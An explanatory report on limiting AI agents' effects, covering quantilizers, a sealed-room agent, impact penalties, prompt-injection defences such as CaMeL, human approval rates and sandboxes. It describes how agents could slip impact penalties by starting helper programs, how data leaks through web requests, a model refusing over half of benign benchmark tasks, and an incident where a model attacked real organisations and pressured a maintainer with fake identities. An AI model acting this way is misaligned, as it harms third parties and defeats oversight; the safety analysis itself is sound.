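So the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted actions. An action on the boundary of the best fraction gets only part of its share, so the first line still holds. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the split so that tied actions receive the remaining probability in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

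If the trusted actions have an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 1%, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. A smaller q improves the score but weakens the guarantee. The table assumes that the scores of the trusted actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| q | Average score | Greatest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copying the trusted actions) | 50 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 95 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 0.1 |
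| 0.1% | 99.95 | 1 |

The worst case can occur. Suppose one trusted action in 100,000 causes a crash that does 100 units of harm, and crashes score highest. The expected harm from a person's action is then 0.001. With q at 1%, the quantilizer causes a crash once in 1,000 choices, for an expected harm of 0.1. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action causes a crash every time.

The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer succeeds. If one trusted plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. It performs roughly as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. That is valuable for writing software or planning a delivery route, but nearly worthless for a problem far beyond human ability. For tasks that need large effects, Taylor suggested requiring low impact only within a restricted domain.

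### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The proof requires that the hidden part of the score contain only losses. If half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden loss of 10, the hidden effects average zero, but a quantilizer with q at 50% might pick only from the half with losses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain optimisation rather than from a quantilizer.

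Carey also tested the idea on three games with misleading scores. One score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned forward until it fell over. Another counted points in pinball, which an agent could collect endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, quantilizers that learned from the better human games achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximising agents did. Compared with agents that simply imitated people, they did substantially better with the robot, at q = 1%, but somewhat worse in the other two games. The guarantee applied only to pinball.

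Long tasks are a further difficulty. Suppose an accident requires six unusual actions in a row, each of which people take one time in ten. People then cause the accident once in a million attempts. If those actions score highest, an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q at 10% takes all six every time. Quantilizing over whole plans again limits the accident rate to at most ten times the human rate, but it requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

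Demski and Garrabrant ask where any trusted distribution would come from. They also caution that an operator who keeps lowering q will see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning. A language model that has learned only to imitate people might supply the distribution, though it would copy their bad plans too. According to a comment in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

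### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

Another approach removes the agent's incentive to influence the outside world rather than limiting its influence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent named BoMAI, whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange text, and the operator gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. When the operator opens the door, the session ends immediately and every remaining step earns 0. The agent maximizes only the current session's reward. It can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the session's rewards are fixed.

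The agent has to learn all of this. In some sessions a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent asks for these sessions more often when it expects to learn more from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that such sessions become rare and that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Two theories of the reward could fit the agent's experience equally well. The reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside might alter after the session. An agent that acted on the second theory would have a reason to influence the outside world.

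The design therefore favours theories that need little memory to work out what happens during a session. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting probability by a number β (beta) below 1. If β is 0.01, a theory that needs three more units starts out a million times less likely. The theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that, after some session, the agent uses only theories in which its reward does not depend on its influence outside.

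The theorem requires a sealed room, an untampered computer and two substantial assumptions. The first is that the agent's theories include the true account of the world, which makes the design impossible to run because the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The second is that any accurate theory with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true account. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ten simple simulated tasks and found that larger environments generally went with wider neural networks. They do not claim this settles the matter, and two of the tasks had environments of equal size but networks 400 and 1,600 units wide.

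The theorem also does not establish how soon the agent becomes safe. For the early sessions, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door is open, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world.

The operator could ask for something useful, such as a research plan or an argument, but has to judge it before leaving. The agent gains by being convincing, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in the next session for the best case against its own proposal. They regard deception as tolerable because people have time to find the errors and try again if the agent has no goals in the outside world. This is reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for a faulty design that people have already built.

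### Would these limits cover a successor?

A limit on effects could stop an AI from getting around a self-modification ban by building a successor or using a helper program, but only if the limit also counts what the successor or helper does.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does count it, because R compares whole worlds. If a helper changed many of the listed facts, the AI would be penalized as much as if it had changed them itself, but a helper with small effects would add little to the penalty. The exempted message is a gap, since it could contain a successor's design. The penalty also depends on how the AI estimates probabilities, so an AI that modified how it makes these estimates might change what R means. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its later versions are too, but they do not find the argument fully reassuring. A ban on self-modification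 would help by protecting the limit on effects.

Naiff and Goel point out that AUP discourages an agent from improving itself, because a more capable agent could achieve more of the extra goals. AUP does much less to discourage an agent from creating helpers. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot whose penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button. The shortest route to its target passes near the button, so the penalty makes the robot take a longer one. But a helper can take the short route without adding to the penalty, because the formula measures only the robot's own abilities. This works only if the robot can't give the helper orders, since the ability to send it to the button would otherwise count as the robot's own. With AUP's stepwise baseline, the robot can do nothing once the helper is running, and it never receives a penalty for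 doing nothing.

The same post points out that a robot might also lower its penalty by restricting its own later movements. A ban on self-modification would stop the robot from doing this by rewriting its program, but not from building the helper.

Naiff and Goel conclude that an agent can use helper programs to get around a penalty on gaining ability, but not a penalty on losing it. The worked examples use small grids with a single extra goal. A larger set of goals would leave less room for this, but a capable agent would have more ways to satisfy them all. Makers who rely on attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore need a separate rule about starting other programs.

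A quantilizer treats building a successor like any other action. If trusted people would build a new AI agent in one task out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q at 1% does so in at most one out of 100. MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximising agent if that would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. But programmers start helper programs every day, so a quantilizer that learned from them would too. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer.

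BoMAI would earn no reward from a successor outside the room, but it would face no penalty for creating one. It could run a helper on its own computer during a session. If the operator asked it to design a better AI, it would earn reward for a convincing design, which people might then build.

### A test on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the AUP penalty to language models. Several weaker models score each action a stronger agent proposes, as well as a cautious default. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's. The system subtracts λ times the penalty from the agent's own score for each action and chooses the action with the highest result.

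Operators set a target rate of bad outcomes, α (alpha), instead of guessing λ. After each action, the system changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and each good one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 good outcomes cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target if the default is always safe and every other action gets some penalty.

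In the main test, an agent wrote three patches, with different amounts of effort, for each of 300 real software problems. In about half the cases, the researchers had secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model reviewed each patch ten times, alongside a few random files from the project. The patch with the least effort was the default.

| Rule | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
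|---|---|---|
| Always take the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Always take the least effort | 0% | 12.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but became much less useful. At a target of 5%, it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points in problems solved that separate the most thorough patches from the default. Much of that loss comes from the reviewers. If flawed and clean patches solved problems equally often, a perfect reviewer could have accepted the 45% of thorough patches that were clean, used the default for the rest, and solved about 19.7% of the problems with no flaws. The penalty is also flawed because it counts differences in either direction, so even a patch that the reviewers rated safer than the default would lose points.

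Limiting violations reduced the agent's score less in a text-based adventure game with ethical choices. The unrestricted agent scored 54.0 with a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target rate of 15%, the agent scored 55.5 and its actual rate was 12.7%. With a target of 5%, its score fell to 39.5. The game has no action for doing nothing, so the default was the choice that broke the fewest rules.

The method requires someone to find out whether each action was harmful. In the coding test the researchers knew, because they had asked for the flaws to be put in, but a company may not discover a flaw for months. The proof still holds if the delay is limited. The method is less useful against disasters, because the system becomes less strict after every good outcome and stricter only after a bad one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it controls an average rate of harm and does not suit extremely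 rare catastrophes, for which operators would have to check individual actions.

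## What do restrictions on today's AI agents cost in practice?

Companies that deploy AI agents mostly use simpler limits than an impact penalty. They decide which files an agent may open, which programs it may run and which actions need a person's approval. Researchers and developers have measured how much several of these limits reduce an agent's usefulness.

Today's agents usually run on frozen weights and act through tools such as a web browser, so they are a partial test of an AI that may act on the world but may not modify itself. It is only partial because many agents keep notes and some can edit their own scaffolding. OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, have a memory and learn how their user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Measurements of today's agents therefore apply to a fairly loose ban on self-modification.

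### Five common restrictions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file.

| Restriction | What the operator does | What happens to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Lets the agent look at files and accounts but change nothing | The agent finds the amount and the user pays |
| Allow-list | Names the tools that the agent may use | The agent pays if the list includes the payment tool |
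| Sandbox | Fixes in advance which files and network addresses the agent can reach | The agent pays if it can reach the bank |
| Spending cap | Sets a maximum for each payment or each week | The agent pays if the bill is under the cap |
| Human approval | Makes the agent wait for consent before certain actions | The agent prepares the payment and the user confirms it |

Products combine these approaches. For apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, OpenAI offers settings that range from always asking, to allowing the agent to read or take low-risk actions, to allowing everything. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, workplace agents need human approval by default for any action that changes data.

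The effect of a spending cap is easy to work out. If the cap is £50 a week, an agent that goes wrong can spend no more than that, and the user has to make only the larger payments themselves. How much the other restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness depends on what a task turns out to need, which is harder to predict.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Many restrictions are meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced one such defence, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea using the example of a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL would handle this task in four steps.

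1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. The software that runs the program keeps a record of where each value came from, so it knows that the summary is based on the notes.
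4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks that record against the operator's policy. If the colleague isn't allowed to read the notes, it can block the message.

The notes might contain a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger. The second model could read it and write a misleading summary, but the program has no step that sends anything to a stranger. Text the agent reads can affect which branch of the program runs next, but it can't add a new branch.

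The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data. Assessments differ on how much CaMeL lowers task performance on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026) reports its own test of CaMeL, in which no attack succeeded but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

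The choice of model explains at least some of the difference. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Dividing the tools left the average difficulty almost unchanged.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
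| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the test with hacking. On the other 45 tasks, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

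The two models that most needed protection, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lost the most usefulness. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points and gained nothing measurable, since no attack had succeeded against it even without CaMeL. An operator who uses CaMeL with GPT-5.5 therefore gives up usefulness for protection against attacks that AgentDojo does not contain. That protection may still be worthwhile for strong models, because AgentDojo's attacks are fairly simple, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers beat every frontier model they tried.

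Using a stronger model doesn't always keep the performance loss small. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 points but Fable 5's by more than 21. Operators also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code to handle that output before seeing any of it.

CaMeL can also fail when agents work together, even if each of them uses it. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The instruction never reached the coordinating agent's planning model, but the agent's program pasted the summary into a request to a third agent, which treated the whole text as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by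 making agents pass data separately from instructions. No attack succeeded after that, though GPT-5.5's score fell further, to 66.0%. Restrictions on an agent do not automatically cover its helpers, which is also the weakness of attainable utility preservation.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most of the tasks that CaMeL agents failed required a further step that the agent could discover only by reading something, and its program did not include that step.

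*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. It introduces 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan along the way. Each task also includes a legitimate instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow. For example, a shop's checkout page may ask the customer to log in first, and the agent may then have to fetch a one-time code from the customer's email. The results with GPT-4o were as follows.

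| Defence | How it works | Tasks solved, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after every use of a tool | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, but lets a second check approve departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses an allow-list at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Keeps an allow-list and updates it during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
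| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored zero with all four main models Li and colleagues tested, which made it no more secure or useful than an agent that is switched off. Tool Filter failed for a similar reason, because it left out tools that seemed irrelevant to the original request. For example, an agent buying shoes may not seem to need access to email until the shop sends a code. Updating the list of allowed tools did not help GPT-4o, although Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 25% of the tasks.

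Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when something unexpected happened, so Li and colleagues told them all to finish without asking. This makes the test harsh on restricted agents. If they could ask the user for access to one more tool, they would probably solve some of the tasks they failed here, though asking would interrupt the user.

Newer defences do better. The defence in *Kairos* (2026) reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% on a benchmark that includes banking and office tasks. When there was no attack, the defended agent solved 85.1% of the tasks and the undefended agent solved 82.7%. On open-ended tasks without attacks, the defended agent solved 51.7% and the undefended agent 53.3%. The gap was larger when those tasks contained attacks, with the defended agent solving 37.1% and the undefended agent 55.5%.

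How much that defence lowers the overall success rate depends on how many tasks contain an attack. The rate falls by about 1.8 percentage points if one open-ended task in 100 contains an attack, and by 10 points if half do. An agent that sorts a company's own files would be near the first figure, and one that reads messages from strangers all day might be closer to the second.

*APPA* (2026) reports a larger drop in task completion under stricter protection. Its guarded agents completed between 64% and 77% of their tasks, and none of 720 attacks on them succeeded. Without the protection, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Few businesses could accept an agent that falls to about a third of attacks, so the alternative to a guarded agent may often be no agent.

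### How carefully do people approve?

Human approval seems to be the most flexible restriction, because a person can consider each action individually. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too.

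In one experiment, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer with something to lose. Even so, permission requests are a weak safeguard if people approve more than four in five dangerous commands.

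Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate automatic check reviews every action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by only about half a percentage point.

Users also avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of those rules allow practically anything. An operator who requires approval for everything may therefore get less oversight than one who requires it occasionally.

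People do look harder at some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They might reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous, but the figure suggests that they read plans. Plans come up less often than single commands, and they describe something the user cares about.

How much time people lose by approving commands is harder to establish. Among business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review than other users. But they may already have been more productive, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. If auto mode accounted for the whole difference, having to approve each command would reduce the number of changes these users submit by about a fifth.

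Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result, but it also reports failures. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the automatic check missed 12% of deliberately designed attacks, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer questions inside a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests by setting limits in advance. In Claude Code, the user defines which folders and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, the operating system enforces those limits, and the agent can run commands within them without asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. If attention declines as it did in the testers' experiment, users would also review the remaining requests more carefully than the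 last ones in a longer series.

Restrictions mainly add maintenance work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability. This is little work for a programmer who spends months on one project, but much more for someone who asks an agent for something different every hour.

A sandbox also restricts only the tools that run inside it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but some of the agent's other tools run directly on the user's computer. An agent with any outgoing network connection can leak whatever it can read, even if its access is read-only. Requesting a web page sends a message to the page's owner, so an agent that can read private files and open any web address can send those files out a piece at a time.

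The sandbox has to be set up correctly too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found the fourth case only after its first search had missed a set of records.

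### What a model did with broad access

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access to measure what they could do at their best. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

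In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity. It later said the incident had caused no real-world harm, though harm had been close in several cases and avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

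A ban on self-modification would not have prevented any of this, because the model could do it with the weights Anthropic had trained and the ordinary tools it already had. It did not break out of its sandbox, since AISI had allowed it to use the open internet. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so erasing an agent's memory between runs would not have fully separated the agents.

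CaMeL would probably not have helped much. It keeps text from outsiders from taking over an agent's plan, but it trusts the model that writes the plan, and here the harmful plan came from the model. A limit on network access works wherever the plan comes from. AISI had opened the connection so agents could download tools, and a list of approved download sites might have kept much of that benefit. The institute already used finer network controls in its other tests, and it now requires a justification for any internet access. Restricting access makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would have the whole internet.

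The case is stronger evidence of what such a model can attempt than of how often one would attempt it in normal use. Errors in some of the task descriptions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

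AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in these reruns but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of it, the newer models might behave worse when they believe the situation is real. An operator who can't tell which explanation is right has a reason to keep the network restrictions even for a model that has done well in tests.

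### What people gain from wider permissions

OpenAI's dots show why users give agents broad access anyway. A dot has its own computer, works between conversations and can use any app its user connects. The everyday uses described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* need quite different permissions.

| Task | What the dot must be able to do | What the user must do if access is read-only |
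|---|---|---|
| Notice that an internet bill has gone up | Read bills or email | Nothing |
| Watch websites for suitable apartments | Browse | Nothing |
| Claim a refund after a television drops in price | Send a request to the shop | Write and send the request |
| Rearrange volunteers' shifts | Change a schedule and perhaps message people | Make every change |

Read-only access preserves most of the value of the first two tasks, which consist of noticing something, but removes much of the value of the last, which consists of a series of small changes. The refund falls in between, and OpenAI handles it by requiring the user's approval. The dot finds the lower price and checks the shop's policy, then starts the request once the user agrees. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that American subscribers can also have ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval, and that dots can sign in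 to websites through a password manager.

Requiring approval for purchases and refund claims adds little inconvenience because people make them only occasionally. Signing in to accounts is the more worrying permission. An agent that reads a stranger's web page while logged in to its user's email combines untrusted text, private information and a way to send that information out, which is everything an attacker using prompt injection needs.

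### Which restrictions are worth their cost?

A restriction is a small burden when an operator can set it without predicting the agent's steps. A sandbox around one project folder lets a programming agent try anything inside it, and a spending cap lets a shopping agent compare any number of shops. Approving an occasional purchase is also a small burden, but approving every command is not worth the effort, because it takes a great deal of attention and catches few dangerous actions.

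Restrictions that fix the plan or the tools in advance suit repetitive work. A company that sends the same kind of summary every day can document its tools once and use CaMeL with a strong model. If GPT-5.5's results carried over, the company would lose perhaps one task in seven, which a person could do instead. For tasks that change along the way, this kind of restriction has so far removed nearly all the agent's usefulness, and an automatic check on each action is the better choice.

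Such a check stops 89% of dangerous commands, which is a large improvement on tired reviewers, but it still lets about 11 in every 100 through. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a deleted folder that the user has backed up. When a single failure could be irreversible, the operator needs to remove the agent's access altogether and give up whatever the agent could have done with it.
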